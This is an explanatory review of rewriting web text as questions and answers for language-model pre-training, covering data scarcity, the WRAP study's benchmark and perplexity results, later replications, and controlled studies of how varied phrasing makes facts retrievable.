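# Rewriting Pre-Training Text as Questions and Answers: Method, Evidence and Risks

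## Pre-training, web text and the idea of rewriting it

A large language model is a program that takes a run of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Pre-training is the first stage of building one. The developer feeds the model a very large body of unlabelled text, most of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the millions to hundreds of billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Whatever the model learns at this stage, from spelling to the capital of Peru, it learns because it helps predict the next token.

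Since 2024, developers have also used a second language model to rewrite part of the text before training, often as questions with answers. They train on the rewritten text alongside ordinary web pages, hoping to ease a shortage of good text and to supply a form of writing that the web mostly lacks.

### Loss, perplexity and test scores

The usual measure of prediction is the loss: take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average over all tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write it out in a form equivalent to this:

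perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all tokens before it) )

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. So the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been picking among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers normally compute this on text that they kept out of training (the validation loss), since a model can lower its loss on the training text simply by memorising it. Some papers report bits per byte instead, which is the same quantity with logarithms to base two, spread over bytes so that it does not depend on how a model cuts words into tokens.

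An epoch is one pass over the training text. Pre-training typically involves one epoch or a few, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Instruction tuning, a shorter round of training on requests paired with good responses, turns the base model into one that answers requests.

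The common way to test a base model is to compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a school science question about whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. The tester puts each word in turn after "Answer:", reads off the probability that the model gives it, and marks the question right if iron's is the highest. Longer answers get lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so testers usually divide by length or make a similar correction. In a variant, the tester labels the options with letters and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The other approach is to let the model write an answer and match it against the correct one. This is closer to how people use models, but it penalises a model that knows the answer and phrases it unexpectedly.

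Whether a test scores the answer text or the answer letters can greatly change the result. Biderman and colleagues tested the same models both ways on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When they switched from scoring the text to scoring the letters, Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, went from 50.1% to 72.4%, while the older GPT-NeoX-20B went from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is about what guessing would give. This sensitivity to format makes question-answer rewriting harder to judge, because the prompts in such tests look much like the rewritten text, and some of a gain in score could come from practice at the format.

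### The raw material

A few collections of raw text, meaning text that no model has rewritten, turn up again and again in this research:

- Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages, and most other collections start from it.
- C4 is Google's cleaned version of a single Common Crawl snapshot, from 2019. Its filters were blunt: they dropped any line without closing punctuation and any page containing a curly bracket.
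- The Pile is an 825-gibibyte English collection that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, put together from 22 sources, among them Wikipedia, patents, court opinions and a filtered piece of Common Crawl.
- FineWeb is the collection of Penedo and colleagues: 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3 trillion tokens of it that a classifier rated as highly educational.
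- DCLM comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*. It consists of a pool of 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text and a much smaller selection from it, DCLM-Baseline, of 3.8 trillion.

### Good text is limited, and repeating it has a cost

Larger models need more text. A rule of thumb from the "Chinchilla" scaling study is that a model makes the best use of a given computing budget at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) calculates that, by this rule, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens. The web grows roughly linearly while the compute used for training grows exponentially, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which bases this comparison partly on Common Crawl's statistics.

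Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that on current trends training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Such dates deserve some caution, since in 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues cited the same group for the estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The two forecasts concern different stocks, though, and high-quality English text is arguably the one that matters here, because developers have plenty of web text but are short of text that passes a strict filter. DCLM-Baseline keeps under 2% of the tokens in its pool, and FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb.

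The obvious remedy is to train on the good text several times, and Muennighoff and colleagues measured how far this goes. They trained more than 400 models on subsets of C4, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. That largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion distinct tokens, ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. To describe the decline after that, they replaced the number of training tokens in the scaling law with a smaller "effective" number:

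D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) then count as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, a small loss, while sixteen count as about 10.5. However long training lasts, the effective amount never exceeds 16 times the original corpus.

The standard reading of this result became that up to four epochs are nearly as good as training on fresh text. In the formula, an extra epoch can be useless but never harmful. However, in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than the single pass. In their experiments, each token repeated in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The value of further epochs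 depended on the size of the model. With the corpus held fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that repetition can do damage, which grows more than proportionally with the number of repeats and more steeply for larger models and smaller corpora.

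These models are small by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger ones. But the trend is a problem for a developer with a fixed stock of good text and a growing model. Rewriting is meant to address this problem. It adds no new facts, but developers hope a model will learn more from seeing the same facts in different words than from seeing the same text again.

### The web contains few questions with answers

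People mostly use language models by asking them things, and web text seldom takes that form. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) gave this as a reason for including a question-answer style in *Rephrasing the Web*, the first large test of rewriting. For *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to sort web pages into 24 formats and ran it over a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens. Question-and-answer forums made up 0.8% of the corpus and FAQ pages 0.4%, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs and 11.5% for product pages. Each page gets a single label, so these figures leave out questions answered within blog posts, and comment sections (8.3%) must contain a fair number too. The share of question-and-answer text is still small after a generous allowance for these.

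Wettig and colleagues also used 512 very small models to predict which mixture of formats would suit two common benchmarks: MMLU, an exam-style test over 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of picking the plausible continuation of a scene. The mixture predicted for MMLU tripled the share of question-and-answer forums, while the one for HellaSwag cut that share by about 40%.

Before it was practical to rewrite text with models, researchers could collect questions that people had already written. The Pile includes the Stack Exchange sites and goes over them twice, in the hope of improving question answering. *CCQA* (Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2021) collected questions on a much larger scale. Many websites mark their questions and answers with hidden tags so that search engines can find them, and the team used these tags to extract around 130 million question-answer pairs from 13 Common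 Crawl snapshots. In a hand check of 400 pairs, 82% made sense as a question with its answer. The team then trained existing models further on the English pairs and reported promising results on several question-answering tests.

CCQA also shows the limits of collecting existing question-and-answer pairs from the web. Only 55 million of the pairs were distinct, and 24 million of those were in English. At an average of 43 words per question and 57 per answer, the distinct pairs total roughly five or six billion words in all languages, which is small compared with a corpus of trillions of tokens. They also cover only what site owners had a commercial reason to tag. After Stack Exchange, the sites contributing the most pages included several for booking hotels and planning trips. Huber and colleagues saw human authorship as an advantage and argued that synthetic text cannot teach a model every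 aspect of natural language, an objection that still applies to rewriting.

### What a rewrite looks like

The following paragraph is invented, place included, but it is the sort of thing a crawler collects:

> We finally walked out to the old ferry house at Tarn Ness last weekend. The county put it up in 1874 for the man who rowed passengers across the inlet, and ferrymen lived there until the road bridge opened in 1931. The walls are slate but the roof is turf, because the winter gales kept taking slate roofs off. Parking is free, bring boots!!

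A question-answer rewrite of it might read:

> When did the county build the ferry house at Tarn Ness, and for whom? The county built it in 1874 for the man who rowed passengers across the inlet.
>
> When did ferrymen stop living in the ferry house at Tarn Ness? They lived there until 1931, when the road bridge opened.
>
> Why does the ferry house at Tarn Ness have a turf roof but slate walls? Winter gales kept blowing slate roofs off.

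The paragraph is the source document. The model that wrote the questions is the rewriting model, and the model that later learns from them is the trained model. Each question names the ferry house in full, so a reader who never saw the paragraph can understand it. The rewrite leaves out the weekend walk, the parking and the boots, and it loses the original writer's voice. Rewriting could also introduce an error. If the second question had been "Why did the ferrymen leave?", the natural answer would be "Because the bridge opened", which is plausible but not quite what the paragraph says.

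### Where the facts come from

Rewriting is easily confused with textbook-style synthetic text, in which a model writes a lesson on a given topic, such as "ferry transport in the nineteenth century", without a source document. The facts in the lesson come from the model's own parameters, while those in a faithful rewrite come from the source document. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting as keeping the information while improving its presentation.

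A model that writes a textbook has to know the subject, which is why early efforts of that kind paid for billions of tokens from GPT-3.5, then a leading commercial model. A rewriting model only has to read and rephrase, so Maini and colleagues could use open models with between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Rewriting also covers obscure subjects that appear on the web, such as Tarn Ness, which no model would mention if asked for a lesson on ferries. Mistakes in a rewrite are in principle detectable, because the rewrite can be compared with the original document.

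Maini and colleagues point out that when a model trained on textbook-style text does well, it is unclear whether the cause is better writing or a choice of topics close to the tests. Rewriting reduces this problem but does not remove it, since someone still chooses the documents and the form. Textbook-style text and rewritten text are both model output, so both raise the concern that models trained on other models' output gradually lose variety and accuracy.

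Niklaus and colleagues call synthetic data a standard component of training by now, and cite one project that rewrote two trillion tokens.

### How much the data matters

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much the choice of text matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser, settings) and a public text corpus. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on the benchmarks of Gu and colleagues. They then estimated how much less computation the later recipes or corpora needed to reach the same score. Better data accounted for a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better model design for a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were largely independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

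The comparison was small. Its largest training budget was 10^19 operations, half of what the smallest DCLM setting uses for a model of 412 million parameters. If the runs followed the usual 20 tokens per parameter, each trained on about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 corpus contains. If so, the 12-fold gain comes from better text rather than more text. Patel and Han suspect that quality matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. They add that much of the benefit of model design came from making very large training runs possible, which an experiment at this scale cannot measure. They did not test whether synthetic text can extend a corpus without harming the model. If it cannot, they argue, the main source of progress in pre-training will stall.

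## The basic procedure and its first large test

In January 2024 Maini and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, released WRAP, short for Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training. *WRAP++* (2026), which extends the method from single pages to pairs of linked pages, credits WRAP with establishing rewriting as a practical method. Niklaus and colleagues consider WRAP foundational research that others later applied to corpora of trillions of tokens. WRAP's design has lasted better than its scores, which are a starting point but no guide to what rewriting does for a model today, because the models were small and the raw text dated from 2019.

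### The procedure

1. Cut the source documents into pieces. The documents were pages from C4, and each piece had at most 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. When the team gave the rewriting model longer passages, it often lost information.
2. Have a rewriting model restate each piece. The team used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of Mistral-7B that already followed instructions, and did not train it further. They wrote prompts for four styles. The easy style was to use "extremely simple sentences that a toddler will understand", and the hard style terse and abstruse language for scholars. For the Wikipedia style the prompt specifies "high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". For the question-answer style, the instruction is to convert the paragraph into "a conversational format with multiple tags" marking questions and answers.
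3. Remove stock openings. Models of this kind tend to begin with a phrase such as "Here's a paraphrase". A script looks for such phrases in the first sentence and deletes everything up to the next colon or blank line. If it finds a telltale phrase but no clean place to cut, it discards the rewrite. From a hand check of the filtered text, the team put the rate of sentences that still contained such phrases at under 0.1%.
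4. Mix the rewrites with raw C4 in equal parts. The trained model then meets each passage in two forms. The raw half is there for its mess, since a model that had only seen tidy text might fail on a user's typos.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the mixture. The team did this at 128 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The main runs of the largest model used 300 billion tokens, more than ten times what the usual rule of thumb suggests for its size.

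Some of the output is neat. Given a sentence about a share that gained $2.11, or about 11 percent, to close at $21.51, the rewriting model wrote one question about the closing price and one about the size of the rise. The output from real web pages was messier. One C4 passage about a used car mixes price listings, complaints about the transmission and an advertisement for wheel rims. The rewrite includes a sensible question about the car's problems, but the answer opens with a stray listing count and a line of pricing boilerplate copied from the page. So the procedure changes the form of a page without necessarily cleaning it, and no step checks whether an answer is right.

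The question-answer rewrites are also easy to read. They score at about a sixth-grade level on a standard readability formula, compared with seventh or eighth grade for C4 and tenth for the Wikipedia style. This is mostly because splitting a sentence into a question and an answer makes both parts short.

### Test scores

The main comparison uses 1.3-billion-parameter models and question-answer rewrites of half of C4. Maini and colleagues tested the models on thirteen benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt. Eight of the benchmarks are general, with questions on topics such as everyday physics and plausible continuations of a passage. The other five cover specialised subjects, mostly science, medicine and mathematics.

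| Training text | Raw tokens available | General average | Specialised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of C4 | 85 billion | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| All of C4 | 170 billion | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| RefinedWeb, a more strictly filtered web corpus | 320 billion | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| Rewrites of half of C4, no raw text | 85 billion | 49.4 | 45.0 |
| Rewrites plus half of C4 | 85 billion | 49.4 | 45.5 |

All of C4 is arguably the fairest baseline, because adding rewrites to 85 billion raw tokens makes a corpus of about 170 billion distinct tokens. The choice of baseline hardly matters on the general tests, where doubling the raw text lowered the average score by 0.1 points. A model this small apparently had all the web text it could use, so rewriting cannot have helped much just by adding more text.

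The gain was uneven. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, accounts for about 40% of the mixture's lead over the model trained on half of C4 on the general tests, and the mixture was slightly behind on HellaSwag. On MMLU every model scored between 23.9 and 25.9, about what guessing gives (25), so the test could not have shown a gain. TinyLlama, a public model of about the same size trained for three epochs on a trillion tokens, was behind WRAP on the general tests, with 47.4, and level with it on the specialised ones, with 45.6. The WRAP scores are averages over three runs, but the tables give no spread, so a difference of half a point is hard to interpret.

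The team also claimed that rewriting makes training roughly three times faster, because a plot of average score against tokens seen shows the model with rewrites reaching the raw-text models' level after about a third as many tokens. When the curve is nearly flat, even a small lead in score can produce a large ratio. The general average for raw C4 rose by little more than a point between a run of 150 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, so a two-point lead corresponds to many tokens. The ratio also leaves out the computation spent on rewriting, which for a single model of this size exceeded the computation spent on training it.

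When Maini and colleagues published the study at the ACL conference in August 2024, they reported different averages for the same comparisons. The mixture now averaged 52.3 on the general tests, against 50.2 for half of C4, and 44.0 on the specialised tests, against 42.4 for all of C4. HellaSwag scores had risen by about 15 points while BoolQ and TruthfulQA scores had not changed, so the team had probably changed how it corrects for answer length. The mixture's lead was about the same as in the earlier version on the general tests and a little smaller on the specialised ones.

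### Perplexity on the Pile

The two versions of the study differ more on perplexity. Maini and colleagues put the improvement at more than 10% in the preprint's abstract and at more than 50% in the conference version's abstract. They do not explain the discrepancy, but the body of both versions has about 50%, so that is presumably the figure they stand by. A 10% cut in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.11, while a halving lowers it by 0.69.

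Even the higher figure needs careful interpretation because it is based on a weighted average of perplexities on 21 parts of the Pile. An average of perplexities, unlike one of losses, depends heavily on the parts where a model does very badly. On scientific papers from ArXiv and posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, the rewrites cut perplexity to nearly a third. C4 prepares a model poorly for some of this material because its curly-bracket filter removed most code and much mathematical notation. A broader raw corpus would probably have been a harder baseline to beat.

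On held-out text from C4 itself, perplexity rose slightly, by less than 1. The team expected this, because a model trained only on C4 spends all its training fitting C4, while one trained on the mixture has to fit two kinds of text. They therefore considered a comparison on C4 unfair and chose the Pile. That choice is reasonable if the aim is a model that copes with many kinds of text, but it means that "better perplexity" here refers to text from outside the training corpus.

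The perplexity curves also suggested a much larger speed-up than the tests did. After 10 billion tokens, the model trained with rewrites had a lower average perplexity on the Pile than the raw-C4 model had after 150 billion. The team preferred to judge speed by the question-answering tests.

### Question-answer style against Wikipedia style

Maini and colleagues trained more 1.3-billion-parameter models to separate the effect of the rewrites' form from the effect of rewriting in general. This time they trained the models for 150 billion tokens, on 35 billion raw tokens and rewrites of them.

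| Training text | General average | Specialised average | PubMedQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw C4 only | 46.2 | 42.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 |
| Wikipedia style + C4 | 46.7 | 40.8 | 46.2 | 36.5 |
| Question-answer style + C4 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 62.2 | 41.4 |
| Wikipedia style only | 45.8 | 42.7 | 59.4 | 36.3 |
| Question-answer style only | 48.2 | 43.8 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Both styles + one copy of C4 | 48.0 | 43.7 | 57.4 | 39.5 |
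| Both styles + two copies of C4 | 47.5 | 44.5 | 61.2 | 40.2 |

With raw C4 mixed in, the question-answer style beat the Wikipedia style by 1.7 points on the general tests and 4.2 on the specialised ones. About three quarters of the specialised gap comes from one test, PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research. The question-answer mixture scored 62.2 on it, and the Wikipedia mixture scored 46.2. Without PubMedQA, the specialised averages are 40.7 for the question-answer mixture and 39.4 for the Wikipedia mixture.

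The 46.2 is also suspect. Raw C4 alone gave 55.0 on PubMedQA and Wikipedia-style text alone gave 59.4, yet a mixture of the two scored well below both. A noisy test seems likelier than a real effect, because it is hard to think of a mechanism for one. Results from the smaller models also suggest noise. At 350 million parameters, enlarging the pool of raw C4 from 15 to 60 billion tokens lowered the PubMedQA score from 50.6 to 46.4.

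The general gap also comes mainly from two tests. Nearly four fifths of it comes from TruthfulQA and BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage (63.3 against 57.0). On the other six tests, the two styles differ by half a point on average. So the question-answer style's advantage in these runs is mainly on tests that resemble the rewrites, and practice at the format could explain some of it.

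Two further results suggest the effect is real, though. The 350-million-parameter models ranked in the same order, with the question-answer mixture ahead of the Wikipedia-style one by 0.9 points on the general tests and 1.8 on the specialised ones. The larger model trained with question-answer rewrites also stayed ahead of the raw-text model when the prompt included 5 to 25 worked examples, which should have shown the raw-text model what was wanted. It averaged 37.2 across six tests, compared with 35.5 for the raw-text model. Most of that lead came from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, and the raw-text model was ahead on HellaSwag and MMLU.

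### Controls

Rewriting might help only because slightly altered copies are harder to memorise. To test this, Maini and colleagues compared rewriting with two simple ways of altering text: replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random. They trained 350-million-parameter models for 15 billion tokens on a pool of only 1.5 billion, so each model would have trained on the same text about ten times. The model trained with Wikipedia-style rewrites had a much lower perplexity on the Pile than the models trained with synonym replacements or deletions, so variation alone does not explain the perplexity gain. The team did not run this control with question-answer rewrites or report test scores for it, so the control bears less directly on the results in the tables.

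Combining styles brought little benefit. Models that had both question-answer and Wikipedia-style rewrites scored slightly lower on the tests than the one with question-answer rewrites and C4, but had a slightly better average perplexity on the Pile. Several styles might still be worth having. In a smaller experiment, the team trained 128-million-parameter models, each on C4 plus one of the four styles, and found that no single style was best on every part of the Pile. If one could pick the best style for each part, perplexity would fall by 16%.

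Leaving out raw C4 hurt perplexity far more than it hurt test scores. With question-answer rewrites alone, the general average fell only from 48.4 to 48.2 and the specialised one from 45.0 to 43.8, but perplexity got considerably worse on many parts of the Pile. The team's explanation is that rewritten text is too clean, with few special characters and none of the tags and odd layouts of real pages, and that the benchmarks don't expose this because they consist of well-written questions and answers. These results support the procedure's equal mix of raw and rewritten text. The team did not search for the best ratio, though later studies have.

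### Whether the rewriting model adds knowledge

Maini and colleagues hold that rewritten text cannot give a model new knowledge and can only help it learn faster. They base this partly on the method's design, since the rewriting model works from a source document. They also point to the specialised tests, where models trained on larger raw corpora tended to score better and TinyLlama, trained on over ten times as much raw text, matched the WRAP model. But average scores on these tests cannot reliably separate new knowledge from faster learning, and TinyLlama's corpus differed from C4 in the type of text it contained as well as in size.

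The team also checked more directly whether the rewrites added content. They computed embeddings of 1,000 source passages and their rewrites. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings of a passage and its rewrite were more alike than those of two random passages or of the two halves of one passage. The team concluded that the rewrites keep the meaning without adding information.

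The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is not, because a similarity score mainly reflects what a text is about and would hardly drop if a rewrite added a fact on the same subject. The team also removed outliers before plotting the scores, which may have hidden some of the worst rewrites. Some of the example rewrites that Maini and colleagues print in the conference version do add facts. A C4 passage about turkey burgers breaks off where the spices are added to the meat, but the Wikipedia-style rewrite adds cooking times of five minutes a side in the skillet and two or three more under the broiler. The used-car passage cuts off the name of the publication that rated the car after "The", and the Wikipedia-style rewrite completes it as The Car Connection. The question-answer rewrites of these two passages add neither detail, so they were more faithful in this tiny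 sample.

The TruthfulQA result is also hard to reconcile with the claim. The score rose from 34.1 with half of C4 to 44.0 with question-answer rewrites alone, the largest improvement on any test, and to 40.6 with the mixture. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may correct misconceptions as it rewrites. If so, it is adding its own knowledge, and the trained model is learning things that the source documents did not contain or got wrong.

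But the explanation does not fit their other runs very well. The same model wrote the Wikipedia-style rewrites, so it should have corrected misconceptions there too. Yet training on those rewrites alone gave a TruthfulQA score of 36.3, about the same as the 36.0 for raw C4, while question-answer rewrites alone gave 43.0. Perhaps Mistral corrects more when it has to write an explicit answer, but it seems at least as likely that the question-answer format itself raises the score. TruthfulQA is also an odd measure of knowledge, since the weaker models trained on raw C4 did better on it. Those with 350 million parameters scored 37.8 and 39.0, while those with 1.3 billion scored between 33.5 and 36.0.

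Researchers still suspect that question-answer text carries over knowledge from the rewriting model. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) used a later question-answer prompt with a 30-billion-parameter rewriting model, then trained a 400-million-parameter model on the output. The trained model averaged 0.208 across 22 tests, compared with 0.190 for raw text, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The gains were clearest in reading comprehension and world knowledge. Yu and Xiong argue that much of the improvement probably came from what the rewriting model already knew, because nothing in the prompt restricted it to the source text. They did not test this directly, and their rewriting model was much larger than WRAP's, so the argument is weaker for WRAP.

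### Two later repetitions

Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, repeated the experiment at Stability AI. They again rewrote C4, using a newer version of the same rewriting model and pieces of up to 350 tokens, and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Across seven tests, the model averaged 57.6 when trained on raw C4 and 59.3 when trained on an equal mix of raw C4 and question-answer rewrites. A mix with all four styles also gave 59.3. The seven tests do not include BoolQ, PubMedQA or TruthfulQA, which makes the gain more convincing than WRAP's. The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, where the score rose from 28.0 to 32.6. Each figure is from one run, and the gain did not carry over to FineWeb-Edu, which was cleaner to begin with.

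Unlike in WRAP, question-answer rewrites alone scored worse than raw C4, averaging 55.7. About four fifths of that loss comes from Lambada, which tests guessing the last word of a passage and where the score fell from 48.2 to 37.3. None of WRAP's thirteen tests is like Lambada, but the drop is consistent with the worse perplexity that Maini and colleagues saw when they left out raw C4. The choice of tests evidently has a large effect on whether rewritten text alone looks better or worse than raw text.

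Pieler and colleagues also reported higher scores than WRAP's on HellaSwag and lower ones on ARC-Easy, which they attributed to differences in training and in the rewriting model. A difference in scoring is the more likely cause, because they compared their scores with those in the WRAP preprint, and most of the difference on these two tests disappears if one uses the conference version instead.

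The Wikipedia style has performed worse. Yu and Xiong applied WRAP's Wikipedia-style rewriting to a newer web corpus, kept only the raw and rewritten text that a quality classifier rated highly, and mixed the two equally. At 400 million parameters, the mixture scored slightly higher than raw text alone (0.195 against 0.190 on their scale). It scored slightly lower at 1.4 billion, and 0.340 against 0.354 at 2.8 billion. They suspect that the rewrites are too uniform and stray too far from the originals, and that both problems matter more as models grow. They did not retest WRAP's question-answer prompt, which was the stronger of the two in 2024.

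## How question-answer text changes which facts a model can recall

A model can memorize a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it. After training on a biography of Abraham Lincoln, it may correctly complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" Completing the sentence is recitation, and answering the question is knowledge extraction. Rewriting the raw text as questions and answers could help by putting its facts into a form that the model can extract.

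When a model trained on the web answers a question correctly, it is hard to know whether it learned the fact from other text or saw the question itself in training, because the web may contain both. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people with six attributes each and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. This work is Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled studies.

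### One invented person under different training

One of these people is Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her basic biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, in the same order as everyone else's. Only the first sentence gives her name. The main model had 124 million parameters and was trained on the biographies about 540 times. After this training, it could predict the start of each attribute from the preceding text more than 99% of the time.

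Allen-Zhu and Li then instruction-tuned the model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model learned the answers for the first half almost perfectly, but its average accuracy on the second half was only 9.7%. Even this figure overstates how much it could recall. The model got a third of the birth dates right, probably because the date comes straight after the name, and always answering "New York" would get 13.7% of the employers' cities right. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better.

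They next changed the biographies and kept the length of training the same.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half's questions |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five with different wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

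The model saw each of the five versions only about a fifth as often as it would have seen a single one, so the gain comes from variety rather than extra exposure. Reordering also helped more than rewording, which matters when choosing a rewriting style. A Wikipedia-style rewrite changes the words but may well keep the facts in the same order, whereas a list of separate questions detaches each fact from the ones around it.

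### Where the model stores a fact

To explain these results, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the attributes inside the trained models, using two kinds of probe. The first works like this:

1. Freeze the trained model, so that nothing it has learned can change.
2. Feed it a biography and stop just before each of the six attributes.
3. At each stop, take the numbers in the model's last layer and train a simple linear classifier to predict all six attributes from them, including those that the text has not yet reached. (The team also allowed a small adjustment to the model's input layer, to suit it to the new task.)

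If the classifier can predict Anya's employer at the first stop, the model can recall the employer from little more than her name. If the classifier succeeds only after "She had a professional role at", the model may need all the sentences before that point to recall it.

With one biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word directly before the employer, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. So the model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who went to MIT, works for Meta Platforms". That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that contains only a name. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers predicted all six attributes almost perfectly from the first stop. Replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence of a single biography raised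 the early accuracy for the employer from about 2% to over 50%. Question-answer rewrites often replace pronouns with names too, as the questions about the ferry house at Tarn Ness did.

The second probe is stricter because the model reads only the person's full name. A linear classifier then tries to predict the person's attributes from the model's internal representation of that name. Across the different versions of the biographies, the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions after instruction tuning. A model stores a fact at a person's name if the fact can be read from its representation of the name alone.

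Probes of this kind show what information is present, not whether the model uses it to answer. Still, the explanation accounts for two odd results: extraction partly succeeds for birth dates, and the employer's city is the hardest attribute to extract. The employer determines the city, so when the employer comes first in the text, the model tends to associate the city with the employer rather than the person.

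### Practice on other people's questions

Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training can also make Anya's facts extractable, without changing her biography. The model sees everyone's biography and the questions about half of the people together from the start of pre-training. With one biography per person, it then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, or 77.7% when Llama, an open model from Meta, had written the biographies in a freer style. The same questions had almost no effect when the model saw them only after pre-training.

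The model first learned the answers about the people whose questions it saw, and then those people's biographies. It learned the biographies of the other half later, and its accuracy on questions about them rose last. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret this to mean that the model stores the first group's facts from the questions, gradually learns how the biographies express the same facts, and then applies this to people for whom it has only a biography. They compare this to a student preparing for an exam from past papers, and they doubt that people normally learn this way. They still recommend putting more question-answer text into pre-training.

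The size of this effect may not carry over to a web corpus. Questions supplied 80% of the training tokens, and accuracy fell when the share was lower. By comparison, the first Llama models got about 2% of their tokens from Stack Exchange. The test questions also had the same wording as the training questions.

Varied text about some people also helped the model recall facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the pre-training data, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and instruction-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrities did not have this effect, and the benefit shrank when the two groups' biographies differed in format.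 Rewriting some pages might therefore help a model recall facts from pages that are not rewritten, but the benefit could be small if the rewrites differ greatly in format from the raw pages.

### More wordings or more practice

Rewriting text as questions and answers states a fact in a new way and also trains the model to retrieve facts on request. How much text needs rewriting depends on which effect matters. A modest number of questions about anything might be enough if the benefit comes from practice at retrieval, but each important fact needs its own rewrite if the new wording is responsible.

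In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) isolated the effect of training on facts in several formats. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts as statements, questions, dialogue, commands and lines of the form "Capital of A: B." Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as plain statements, and could complete those statements almost perfectly. When given the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy produced the right capital 0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

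The practice does not need to contain true facts. The second copy still scored 63.9% when the earlier lines paired each country with another country's capital, and it scored 90.0% when those lines were about currencies. A small amount of practice also had a large effect. Writing 5% of the new facts in the additional forms raised the score on the rest to 38.1%, while rewording those same facts as other statements gave 0.3%.

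However, practice carried over to new facts much better than to new forms of request. The successful prompt closely resembles one of the practised forms. Practice raised accuracy only from 3.9% to 16.5% for "X's capital is", which shares no pair of adjacent tokens with any practised form, and accuracy fell for one rephrased statement. The last few words before the answer mattered most.

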